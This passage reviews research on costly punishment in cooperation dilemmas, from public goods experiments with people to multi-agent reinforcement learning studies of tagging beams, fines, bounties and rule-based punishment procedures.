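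Accurate information about contributions seems to matter just as much. In a long experiment where players saw contributions accurately and fines were strong, groups soon reached almost full cooperation and hardly used fines after the first few rounds. When players saw one another's contributions imperfectly, fines of the usual strength raised contributions a little but significantly reduced net earnings, and participants kept punishing throughout the game. Under those conditions, the threat of fines never becomes enough on its own, because players who have contributed can still look like defectors.

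Punishment benefits groups in the long run if their members stay together, see what everyone did and can't take revenge. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues in which people cooperated more when others could punish them. It also notes that groups need many interactions to recover the cost of punishment.

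### Choosing to join a group that punishes

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would play with punishment. If people could choose, they might avoid groups that could fine them, and punishment would then matter little even if it worked well. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) examined whether people would do so in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the original materials in seven European laboratories, with 144 participants in each, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

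Twelve people play for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chooses between a community with sanctions and one without. They then play a public goods game with the others in their community. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the community's members. Everyone receives another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning community can spend on fining or rewarding one another. Each token spent takes three tokens from the person fined or gives one to the person rewarded. Before choosing again, participants see what people in both communities contributed and earned.

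A player who contributes nothing and is not fined earns at least 40 tokens. If everybody contributes fully and nobody punishes, each player earns 52. In the final round of the original experiment, 93 percent of the 84 participants were in the sanctioning community. On average, they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, so they were losing almost nothing to punishment by then. The few in the other community contributed an average of 3.2 tokens and earned 41.9.

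Lo Iacono and colleagues counted a replication as successful if a large majority of participants were in the sanctioning community in the final round, and if contributions and earnings were higher there than in the community without sanctions. Five laboratories met all three criteria. The share of participants who ended up in the sanctioning community was 96.5 percent in Zurich but only 64 percent in Oxford.

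In Oxford and Warsaw, average earnings were higher with sanctions, but not significantly so. Contributions in Warsaw were high in round 30, when members of the sanctioning community gave 18 tokens on average. That would have left them with an average of 50.8 tokens if nobody had punished, but fees and fines still took 5, so they ended the round with 45.8.

These results answer the worry that people would flee from punishment, at least among participants in European laboratories. They are less useful for measuring how much punishment itself adds to earnings, because the sanctioning community could also reward its members and people chose which community to join. In Zurich, the final comparison was between 139 people who had chosen sanctions and 5 who hadn't.

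### A resource in real time, and what talking adds

In a public goods game, everyone can see that cooperating means contributing 20 tokens. Cooperating is harder when people harvest from a shared stock, because they have to work out when, where and how fast to take from it. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) studied this problem in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*. Five participants moved figures around a shared on-screen grid and collected tokens in real time. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained nearby, much like the apples in the world that Perolat and colleagues later built for artificial agents. In some conditions participants could pay to take tokens away from one another, in others they could exchange text messages between rounds, and in others they could do both.

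Participants were willing to pay for fines here too, but fines alone didn't increase the harvest, even before subtracting what they cost. Groups did better when they could talk, and punishment was associated with larger harvests only when talking was also allowed. One likely reason is that a fine carries little information. Someone who is fined may not know whether the complaint is about harvesting too fast, trespassing on another person's corner or stripping a patch, whereas a short conversation can produce a plan that everyone understands.

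Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had found something similar in their simpler resource game. Groups that could fine each other but not talk harvested more sensibly, but lost the benefit to the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result, and seldom had to fine anyone.

A group that hasn't settled what its members owe can still use fines to enforce a standard, but not a predictable one. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could cooperate with a small local group or a larger global one. Punishment increased cooperation, but some groups reached mutual cooperation at the global level, others at the local level and others at a mixture of the two. Participants were more likely to punish non-cooperation, so they agreed that giving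 nothing was wrong but differed on whom one should give to.

The broadest evidence on earnings comes from *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025). Most experiments change only one or two features of the game, which makes it hard to tell why their results disagree. This study varied 14 features together, sampling 360 combinations and collecting 147,618 decisions from 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss, depending on the combination.

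Because the effects vary so widely, there is no general answer to whether punishment raises people's earnings. The variation is systematic, since the models that Alsobay and colleagues fitted to the data predicted the results of new experiments better than laypeople or experts did. The features also interact. For example, how much a longer game improves the effect of punishment depends on whether the group can communicate, so the 50-round result may not carry over to a game that differs only in whether players can communicate.

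### Punishment outside the laboratory

The participants in most of these experiments were students in rich countries. Researchers who ran punishment games in 15 very different populations found some willingness to pay for punishment in every one, but the amount varied widely. In some places, people also punish those who contribute more than they do, which was rare in the laboratory experiments in Zurich and London.

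A more basic criticism is that the experiments offer a form of punishment that people seldom use elsewhere. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, accepts the experimental evidence that people get angry at free riders and will pay to hurt them, but argues that this doesn't show that costly punishment by individuals sustains cooperation in real communities. In the small societies anthropologists have described, offenders more often face gossip, ridicule or exclusion, which require little of each participant, and groups tend to coordinate serious penalties rather than leave them to one angry individual.

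Fehr and Gächter support their view with an example that arguably fits Guala's better. During the British miners' strike of 1984, communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate people who supported the rival union, and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. The penalty for the target was severe, but a neighbour who joined in gave up little, such as an evening at the cinema. In the laboratory game's terms, the fine was very large relative to the fee, and the whole community shared the fee.

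One reply to Guala is that an effective threat of punishment rarely has to be carried out. Gächter and colleagues' long-running groups rarely fined anyone either, and an observer who saw only the later rounds might have concluded that punishment played no part in their cooperation. The reply is weaker where people break a rule in plain view and go unpunished. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) staged such violations in an Athens underground station by littering and blocking the walking side of the escalator, and most bystanders did nothing. According to Engelmann and Nikiforakis, the experiment showed that fear of retaliation is an important reason people hold back, and the standard laboratory game removes this fear by keeping punishers anonymous.

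## Agents that tag each other in common-pool resource games

Anger seems to make people punish even when they gain nothing by it. Independent learners have no such motive, so they will penalise one another only if they learn by trial and error that it increases their own reward. In 2017, Perolat and colleagues added a time-out beam to their apple world, where patches regrow more slowly as agents strip them. Groups with the beam recovered from the collapse described earlier. Tang and colleagues list the experiment among attempts to add punishment to multi-agent learning, but the results suggest that the agents mostly used the beam to compete for apples and guard territory.

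### The beam and the four measures

Twelve agents, each training its own Q-network, share an open map for episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. In the main run, the beam is 10 squares long and 5 wide, and any agent it hits is out of the game for 25 steps.

In a similar game that Janssen and colleagues ran with people, participants paid a fee to reduce someone's score. In the agents' game, a hit doesn't directly change anyone's reward. The target loses 25 steps of harvesting, or 2.5 percent of the episode, and the agent that fires loses the time it spends chasing and aiming. Perolat and colleagues consider this more realistic than a fine because the penalty affects what happens in the game world, not only the scores.

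An individual agent's reward reveals little about how the group is doing, so they track four measures. For a single episode with *N* agents and *T* steps, let *R<sub>i</sub>* be the number of apples that agent *i* collects and *R* the group's total. Efficiency *U* and equality *E* are then

$$U=\frac{R}{T},\qquad E=1-\frac{1}{2NR}\sum_{i,j}|R_i-R_j|.$$

Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/12 if one of the twelve takes everything.

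Sustainability *S* and peace *P* are

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i,\qquad P=N-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i b_i,$$

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the average step at which agent *i* collects its apples, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps it spends in time-out. Sustainability is about 500 if agents harvest evenly throughout the episode, but only 100 if they pick everything at an even pace in the first 200 steps. Peace is the average number of agents in play. It is 12 if nobody fires, and it takes 40 hits per episode to lower it by 1.

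### Collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, which they call naïvety, the stock stays healthy and efficiency is near its peak. Agents soon stop firing because it brings no benefit while apples are plentiful, and peace rises.

The second phase, tragedy, is the collapse described earlier. It begins around episode 900, and efficiency and sustainability both drop sharply. At its worst, the apples run out about halfway through an episode.

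The recovery starts near episode 1,500, in a phase called maturity. When apples are very scarce, an agent can gain by tagging a rival and taking the apples the rival would have picked. Agents learn this first under those conditions, then gradually start tagging when apples are more plentiful too. Peace declines steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climb to slightly above their original levels.

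Perolat and colleagues argue that time-outs reduce the number of agents harvesting at any moment. A simplified example shows why this could be enough to sustain the apple stock. Suppose a map has 50 empty sites, each with more than four apples nearby, so that about 5 apples regrow per step. Twelve agents that each pick an apple every second step remove 6 per step, and the stock shrinks. If three of them are always in time-out, the other nine remove only 4.5 per step, and the stock grows regardless of which three are missing or whether any agent has learned restraint.

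In a comparison run without the tagging beam, sustainability ended considerably lower, and agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. The beam therefore helped, but this comparison can't separate the effect of having fewer harvesters from any deterrent effect, because disabling the beam removes both.

### Territories and walls

An agent can also use the beam to keep others away from part of the map. An agent that leaves an apple on a patch shared by twelve agents can expect only about a twelfth of the resulting regrowth, but it gets all of the regrowth on a patch it has to itself. Exclusion can therefore make restraint worthwhile for a selfish agent, as it was for the single agent that learned to harvest sustainably on its own map.

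To see whether agents would learn this, Perolat and colleagues ran an experiment in which only one of the twelve agents could tag. That agent settled in a small area, drove the others out and generally kept its apple stock healthy. It collected more apples than the others while moving over less of the map. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining area, so the tagger didn't make the group as a whole more restrained.

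In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the maps differed in how easy it was to keep others out. Two maps had walled regions with a single entrance each, a third had extra entrances, and a fourth had no interior walls. Outcomes were more unequal where exclusion was easier. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but the other agents never caught up if one region had denser apples that regrew faster.

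Both experiments match how people manage real fisheries, where communities have often divided the water into territories. They also show that the agent guarding a well-kept stock may get most of the harvest, a drawback that efficiency and sustainability don't measure.

### Whether the agents punished overharvesting

Tagging has several features of peer punishment. The agent that tags gives something up, the target's payoff falls and, in this game, the group ends up better off. But a sanction is also a response to what the target did, which none of the four measures records. Peace measures how many agents are in time-out, but not whether they had stripped a patch or left apples to regrow.

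By the deterrence condition, a penalty encourages restraint only if overharvesters receive it more often than restrained agents do. If agents tag whoever stands between them and the nearest apples, both groups are tagged about equally often, and a longer time-out doesn't make restraint more attractive. A restrained agent could even be tagged more often, because it stays near a healthy patch that others want.

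The order in which tagging developed also suggests that agents tagged to compete. They first tagged rivals to take the apples themselves, and later tagged when apples were more abundant and picking one did less harm. Tagging increased as the stock recovered, whereas in the long experiments with people, groups that had established cooperation rarely needed to fine anyone. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Q-learners can drift back to overharvesting once penalties stop, so tagging might have to continue to deter them.

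When apples are scarce, tagging another agent may be both competition and punishment. An agent approaching the last apple in a patch is a rival for that apple and is also about to overharvest, so tagging it can save the patch. But the tagger gains reward if it then eats the apple itself, which does the same damage. An agent has a reason to leave the apple only if it can keep others away long enough for the patch to regrow.

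Researchers could test this more directly by recording what each target was doing just before it was tagged, and whether it harvested less afterwards. They could also put agents in time-out at random, at the same rate as in the recovered groups. If the stock recovered equally well, the choice of targets would have contributed little to the recovery. On present evidence, defended territories and fewer harvesters are enough to explain the results.

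### Tagging as the uncooperative act

In the Gathering game, Leibo and colleagues used almost the same beam to measure defection. Two agents collect apples worth a reward of 1 each, and two hits from the beam remove a rival for a set time. As in the commons game, tagging itself brings no reward. Unlike in that game, a picked apple reappears after a fixed delay, however many others remain, so neither agent can destroy the stock. Since there is no overharvesting to prevent, the only reason to tag a rival is to have the apples to oneself.

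Leibo and colleagues classified policies by how often an agent fired its tagging beam while both agents were in play. They trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps while varying how quickly apples reappeared and how long a tagged agent stayed out. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. A designer who thought of the beam as a deterrent might have expected longer time-outs to reduce firing.

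When aggressive and peaceful policies played each other, most of the settings that produced a social dilemma had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent gains by removing a peaceful one, and a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one does worse than it would by firing back. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time to collect apples alone.

Agents that valued future rewards more also fired more, probably because the benefit of a hit comes later, once the rival has gone. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Peaceful behaviour was easier to learn here because aiming at a moving opponent is harder than collecting apples. More patient or more capable learners may therefore become more aggressive if tagging earns them more reward.

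The commons game contains a similar dilemma. Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of taggers late in training and found that an agent earned more by tagging, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent tags. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. Some tagging helped the group by conserving the stock, but tagging beyond that level made the group worse off.

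### Envy, guilt and a fining beam

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a reason to penalise others that does not depend on taking their apples. They replaced the time-out with a fine. An agent that hits another loses 1, the value of an apple, and its target loses 50. An agent that misses loses nothing. The fine is therefore 50 times the fee, far above the 1 to 4 times common in experiments with people.

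Five agents learned by an actor-critic method, a form of policy gradient that also estimates future reward. Some also received a pseudoreward, an internal reward that the environment doesn't pay, based on a model of inequity aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agent *i*'s total reward at each step is

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

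Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the ordinary reward and *e<sub>i</sub>* is a running total of the agent's rewards, with older rewards counting for less. The running total is necessary because agents rarely eat apples at the same step. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others have recently earned more, and the β term lowers it when the agent has earned more. Hughes and colleagues compare the first to envy and the second to guilt.

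Their strongest results used α = 5 and β = 0.05. With five agents, a single rival that is 8 ahead lowers an envious agent's reward by 10 at every step. The agent can eliminate this gap by fining the rival, which lowers its own reward by only 1. Firing can therefore benefit the agent immediately, even if it never collects the apples its target leaves behind.

They tested both motives in two games. Harvest is a version of the commons game, where cooperating means leaving apples to regrow. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water and slows the growth of apples in a separate field. Agents must leave the field to remove the waste, which earns them nothing, but everyone can eat the resulting apples. The ordinary learners failed to cooperate in either game, although they had the fining beam too.

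In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. Guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. The group ate many more apples than before but lost a great deal of reward to punishment. When the collective return includes fines and fees, each hit lowers it by 51, which cancels the reward from 51 apples.

Cleanup gave the opposite result. Envy didn't improve cooperation, but in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high return without losing much to fines. Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. In Harvest, an agent can avoid a fine by taking fewer apples, so the fine discourages the harmful act at the moment it happens. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent from picking apples, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

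Delaying the envy signal in Harvest, or the guilt signal in Cleanup, removed its benefit. Without these signals, an agent has to connect a small act of overharvesting with a shortage that may come hundreds of steps later. A prompt fine gives it an earlier signal to learn from.

Fining by envious agents is closer to punishment than tagging was in the commons game, because it depends on how much others have recently taken. But the envious agent reacts to high earnings, not to damage, so an agent that earns a lot by picking from a full patch could be fined, while one that eats the last apple of a poor patch could escape. In their mathematical account, Hughes and colleagues assume that fines fall mainly on defectors. They justify this by suggesting that harvesting less may be the easiest way to avoid the punisher, and that punishers may avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation.

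### The beam in later test suites

Both games became standard tests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a test suite in which agents train in one group and are then placed among unfamiliar agents. It includes Clean Up and three versions of Commons Harvest. In the Open version, every agent can reach every patch. In Closed, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend, and in Partnership, defending a room takes two agents. The Closed and Partnership maps are thus designed so that agents can prevent overharvesting by keeping others out.

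The second version of the suite has 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios (*marl-jax*, 2023). The beam has a different role in some of them. In Territory: Inside Out, agents claim walls by painting them, and the beam immobilises an agent on the first hit and eliminates it on the second (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025). The norm-learning agents of Vinitsky and colleagues use the beam as a public sanction.

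Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt nine of these games to run much faster and trained groups of seven on the Harvest maps. They used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and compared agents that maximised their own reward with agents that shared a common one. Mean returns were as follows:

| Map | Own reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 338 |
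| Partnership | 69 | 342 |

Selfish agents could defend the rooms in Closed and Partnership by zapping intruders back to a starting point, but they earned hardly more there than on the open map. On all three maps they left fewer than two apples on average, compared with about 18 to 24 under a common reward. Giving selfish learners a beam therefore doesn't seem to lead generally to the recovery seen in 2017.

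Several differences could explain this. Apples in SocialJax regrow at a rate of at most 0.025 per step, a quarter of the highest rate in the original game, so an overharvested patch is harder to save. The number of agents, the learning method and the effect of a hit also differ. The researchers measured cooperation by counting the apples left on the map, so we can't tell whether agents rarely fired or fired without protecting the apples.

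Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether the choice of target matters. They used fines instead of time-outs, and each fine reduced the punisher's reward as much as the target's. Their method first trains a detector to predict which action by another agent would most reduce the punisher's reward. It then punishes actions the detector rates as harmful, but does so less often if past fines haven't worked.

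They compared the full method with a version whose detector had random, untrained settings, and with another that punished every detected defection. The collective returns below exclude the costs of punishing:

| Game | Full method | Untrained detector | Always punishes detected defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
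| Foraging | 439 | 61 | 439 |

In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. When the detector is untrained, fines have little connection to this behaviour, and the group earns almost nothing. Punishing less often after failure made almost no difference here, because agents soon stopped defecting when fines accurately targeted defection. It did reduce the losses from punishing opponents whose fixed strategies never responded.

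These results are good evidence that poorly aimed penalties are a major reason punishment fails among learners. But the detector identifies harm to the punisher, which isn't always harm to the group. In a game like Gathering, it might classify a rival's ordinary apple picking as defection, because every apple the rival takes is one the punisher can't have.

A language model can write down why it zaps another agent. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, into a harvesting game with hidden rules about the value and regrowth of apples. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps and could not talk to each other. A zap sent its target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps, but took no points.

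Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Teams of only Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept it productive for much longer than the others by waiting for apples to regrow. In a mixed team with four other models, the Opus agent stopped waiting after it found that its rivals ate the apples it left. After one trial it identified agent E as the main overharvester and noted, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." The agent had at least connected the beam with overharvesting, but two hits would have frozen E for only 24 of the 400 steps.

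## Who pays for enforcement when agents learn

An agent that keeps zapping an overharvester gives up harvesting time, but every agent in the orchard can eat the apples this saves. The public goods game has the same problem. When one of four players defects, the three contributors end the round with 24 tokens each instead of 32, so turning the defector into a contributor is worth 8 tokens a round to each of them. Suppose a 15-token fine would achieve this, for a fee of 5. Over the next round, a contributor's gain depends on who pays the fee:

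| Contributor's choice | Another contributor punishes | Nobody else punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | 3 | 3 |
| Leave it to the others | 8 | 0 |

A contributor gains by punishing if nobody else will, but it would rather leave it to someone else, which is called second-order free riding. If all three contributors decide independently and use the same probability, then in the only equilibrium each punishes about 21 percent of the time. The defector then escapes punishment in about half of all rounds.

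### Why learners stop punishing

The table assumes that one fine is enough. The Q-learner in the earlier example needed sixteen, which would cost a lone punisher 80 tokens, or ten rounds of the extra income. The other two contributors would get the same extra income without paying any fees. The lone punisher profits only if it values later rewards enough. At γ = 0.99, the fees have a discounted value of 74 tokens and the later gains 681. At γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 41 tokens for the fees and 15 for the gains.

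A learner may stop punishing even when this sum favours punishing. If it has no memory of earlier rounds, it sees the next round the same way whether or not it punished. Once the defector starts contributing, the learner's estimates for punishing and not punishing both rise, and the 5-token gap between them remains.

Memory of the previous round helps only a little. The first fine doesn't change the defector's behaviour, so the punisher loses 5 tokens and gains nothing. If the defector changes later, the cause could be this punisher's fines, another player's fines or random exploration.

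The same pressure exists in evolutionary models, where agents copy successful members of the population instead of learning from their own reward. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) uses the usual set-up, in which punishers contribute as cooperators do and then give up some of their own payoff to fine every defector in their group. Punishers therefore earn less than the cooperators in their group whenever a defector is present.

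### Letting punishers keep the fine

The most direct remedy is to make punishing profitable. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) removes the fee for punishing and transfers the fine from the target to the punisher. Each Q-learner chooses whether to cooperate or defect and, at the same time, which of these actions, if either, to penalise in its partner. The fine applies only if the partner takes that action, so the punisher loses nothing by guessing wrong.

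Pairs of agents first played a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector gained 1.5 while its partner lost 0.5. Without penalties, some pairs ended in mutual defection. With a penalty of 2, pairs consistently reached full cooperation after about 500 steps.

They then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game, pairing agents at random for the penalties. More than 90 percent of agents learned to cooperate, but the penalties were very large compared with the gain from defecting. In the group of 64, a defector gained about 0.97 per step, and the penalty in the most closely analysed runs was 160. Larger penalties produced more cooperation. Each penalty moves reward from one agent to another, so counting the penalties doesn't change the collective return.

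Agents learned to punish before they learned to cooperate. In the first 500 steps, many defected while penalising defection in others. Later, about 50 of the 64 agents cooperated and penalised defection, about 10 others cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation.

These numbers satisfy the deterrence condition. A defector had roughly a 79 percent chance of being penalised and a cooperator about 22 percent, so defecting raised the expected penalty by about 90 per step. But cooperators were so numerous that they received most of the penalties. By this calculation, they received about four for every one that went to a defector.

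By the same arithmetic, once nearly everyone cooperates, an agent that penalises cooperation collects about 150 per step, compared with about 10 for one that penalises defection. Most agents could therefore have earned far more by switching to penalising cooperation, and if enough of them had, cooperation would no longer have been worthwhile. Schmid and colleagues found a related instability in the two-player game, where the strategies cycle and there is no stable equilibrium. They suggest that learning may settle on cooperation because agents explore less over time.

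In a separate test with 16 agents, those that could penalise others earned more late in training than those that couldn't, regardless of how many there were of each. Letting punishers keep the fine therefore removes the incentive to leave punishment to others. But something has to enforce the transfer, and an agent with the right to take 160 from others can take it from cooperators as well as defectors.

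### A bounty for punishing defectors

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) reward agents only for punishing defectors. Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds. After each round under direct punishment, the two partners each decide whether to punish the other. Under third-party punishment, two agents picked at random from outside the pair each decide whether to punish one of its members. A third version allows both.

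Punishing costs the punisher 10 points and the target 3. If the target defected, the environment then pays the punisher a bounty of 7 points in one scheme and 12 in the other, an idea adapted from an earlier berry-gathering game. Punishing also changes the punisher's reputation:

| Act | Punisher's points | Target's points | Sum | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish a defector, bounty of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 | +2 |
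| Punish a defector, bounty of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Punish a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 | −3 |

Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracts 1. Every agent can see these running totals, which are always accurate. In half of the regimes, each agent uses them to choose a partner at the start of an episode, and the chosen agent can't refuse. Popular agents therefore play more rounds. An agent that punishes defectors builds a reputation that attracts partners, which could in principle offset the fee.

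When the bounty was small enough that punishing a defector lost the punisher 3 points, agents in every regime stopped punishing and ended up defecting. With a larger bounty, punishers gained 2 points, and agents in every regime learned to cooperate. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each regime 20 times for 2,000 episodes and conclude that reputation and partner choice aren't enough to overcome second-order free riding among such learners.

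There are several likely reasons. Punishing reduces an agent's reward immediately, but the agent can't attract a new partner until the next episode, up to ten rounds later. At the discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for only 35 percent of its value. The reputation score also combines cooperation and punishment, so an agent that defects and punishes a defector gains 1 point, the same as one that cooperates and punishes nobody. Even with the larger bounty, agents learned to choose cooperators nearly every time but did not learn to favour punishers in general.

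### The early wave of unjust punishment

Under direct punishment, where the bounty was larger, agents punished more during roughly the first 140 episodes than in any other regime, but a smaller share of that punishment fell on defectors than in any other regime. Dasgupta and Musolesi call the punishment of cooperators unjust. While unjust punishment was common, agents had little reason to learn to cooperate, and both reputations and collective return (including fees, fines and bounties) declined.

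Widespread defection eventually corrected this, because it gave agents many chances to learn that punishing defectors benefited them. From about episode 140, they increasingly punished defectors, and soon punished almost no one else. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. By episode 475, agents under direct punishment punished less than those in any other regime. About 10 percent of actions were still defections, probably because defectors now received so few punishments.

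With third-party punishment, more of the early punishment fell on defectors, so cooperation spread sooner and reached a higher level. But agents never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose so quickly that some agents saw too few defectors to learn whom it was beneficial to punish.

Agents that could use both direct and third-party punishment cooperated earliest and most, but earned the lowest collective return throughout training. They had twice as many chances in each interaction to punish a cooperator by mistake, and each mistake reduced the collective return by 13 points. Direct punishment with partner choice produced slightly less cooperation than third-party punishment but the highest final return.

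The comparison is imperfect because the researchers gave each regime the inputs that worked best for it. Agents saw reputations when deciding whether to cooperate in the regimes with third-party punishment, but not in those with direct punishment alone. In both cases, the researchers hid reputations from agents deciding whether to punish, because showing them led to widespread defection. Agents who saw reputations probably punished others for their past behaviour, so a former defector gained less by starting to cooperate.

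Partner choice raised cooperation under direct punishment and removed a small cycle in which agents cooperated more and then defected again, but it slightly slowed learning under third-party punishment. The general pattern was similar in populations of 5 to 30 agents.

### Where the bounty comes from

Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the bounty to legal systems in which enforcers could take an offender's property. The comparison doesn't fit their numbers well, because the target loses 3 points and the punisher receives 12, so the other 9 must come from elsewhere. The environment also identifies defectors without error. Peers carry out the punishment, but whoever provides the bounty fills much of the role of a central authority.

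Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, worked out mathematically how such payments affect a separate population of third-party punishers. Each punisher oversees one player in a public goods game and pays α to fine that player if it defects. Let δ<sub>D</sub> be the extra payoff that the environment gives an agent for being a punisher when the player it oversees defects, and δ<sub>C</sub> the extra payoff when that player cooperates. If *x* is the share of players who cooperate, punishers become more common when

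$$\delta_C\,x+(\delta_D-\alpha)(1-x)>0.$$

If overseeing cooperators earns no extra payoff, the sign depends only on whether δ<sub>D</sub> exceeds α. Dasgupta and Musolesi's two bounties fall on opposite sides of this threshold, at −3 and +2, which is consistent with how their learners behaved.

Other combinations give less orderly results. If punishers earn more than non-punishers only while players cooperate, the population can settle at full cooperation or full defection, depending on where it starts. If punishers earn more only while players defect, the two populations cycle. Punishers make defection unprofitable and cooperation spreads, but punishers then earn less than non-punishers and become rarer, so defection returns. Wang and colleagues warn that even a simple payment scheme can have complicated effects.

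The bonus that lowered cooperation in the earlier experiment with people did not depend on what the target had done. Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners, by contrast, lose 10 points by punishing a cooperator, so they have no reason to punish everyone.

### Punishing by rule

Tang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that punishing brings a direct reward. Their agents pay a fee equal to the fine they impose and receive nothing in return. A fixed procedure called Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation determines whom the agents punish and how heavily.

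The detector in agent *i* is a neural network that, for a given situation, assigns probabilities σ to the actions another agent could take. Before the agents learn how to play, training adjusts the detector to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-r_i+\beta H(\sigma)\right],$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s own reward. The first term shifts probability toward whichever actions by the other agent hurt *i* most. *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and it keeps the detector from putting everything on a single action.

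An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, which is 0.2 with five possible actions. The strength of the punishment is the action's probability divided by the highest probability of any action. If the worst action has a probability of 0.5, an agent that takes an action with a probability of 0.25 gets half the full fine, and the punisher pays half the full fee.

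The agent is less likely to punish an opponent if punishing that opponent has failed in the past. The procedure divides time into windows and counts a window as a failure if the opponent still defected, and did so at least as often as before. The agent punishes with probability 1 minus the share of failed windows, so if its fines failed in three of five earlier windows, it punishes the next defection with probability 0.4.

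In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, agents that gave nothing received the full fine. Those that gave a tenth of the usual amount received 79 percent of the fine, those that gave a fifth received 70 percent, and full contributors were not fined. These graded fines provide the marginal deterrence described earlier.

The main tests used four grid games. In addition to the Coin Game, they were:

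- **Snowdrift**, with four agents. Clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 points and costs the one that clears it 4.
- **Stag Hunt**, with four agents. A stag is worth 10 shared points but takes at least two hunters, while an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point.
- **Foraging**, with twelve agents. Ordinary berries are worth 3 points. A few agents can also pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently cuts the value of ordinary berries to 1.

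The procedure led agents to cooperate in all four games, while independent learners with only a punishing action failed in every one. D3C, a method in which agents mix their rewards with one another's, did well in the Coin Game and Snowdrift. In the Stag Hunt its agents waited too long to hunt, and in Foraging they did worse than the independent learners.

Two of the other methods gave agents a pseudoreward for punishing, and both show that rewarding punishment can hurt performance. Agents in Schmid and colleagues' scheme neglected the rewards of the game itself and did worse than ordinary independent learners in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging. The other method rewarded agents for punishing in line with a group consensus. In the Coin Game, its two agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

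Tang and colleagues trained agents to choose both their moves and their punishments to maximise the whole group's reward. Such agents have no motive to leave punishment to others, but they also failed in all four games, so second-order free riding can't be the only obstacle. The effect of a punishment is hard to learn, even for an agent willing to give up reward to punish.

The fixed procedure avoids both obstacles, because an agent trained on its own reward can change how it plays but can't decide to stop punishing. This works as long as the agents' owners leave the procedure in place. In the five-agent public goods game, a defector gains 0.4 and faces up to four fines of 0.7. Any one owner could still free ride by switching off their agent's punishing, which would save the fees while they kept benefiting from the others' cooperation.

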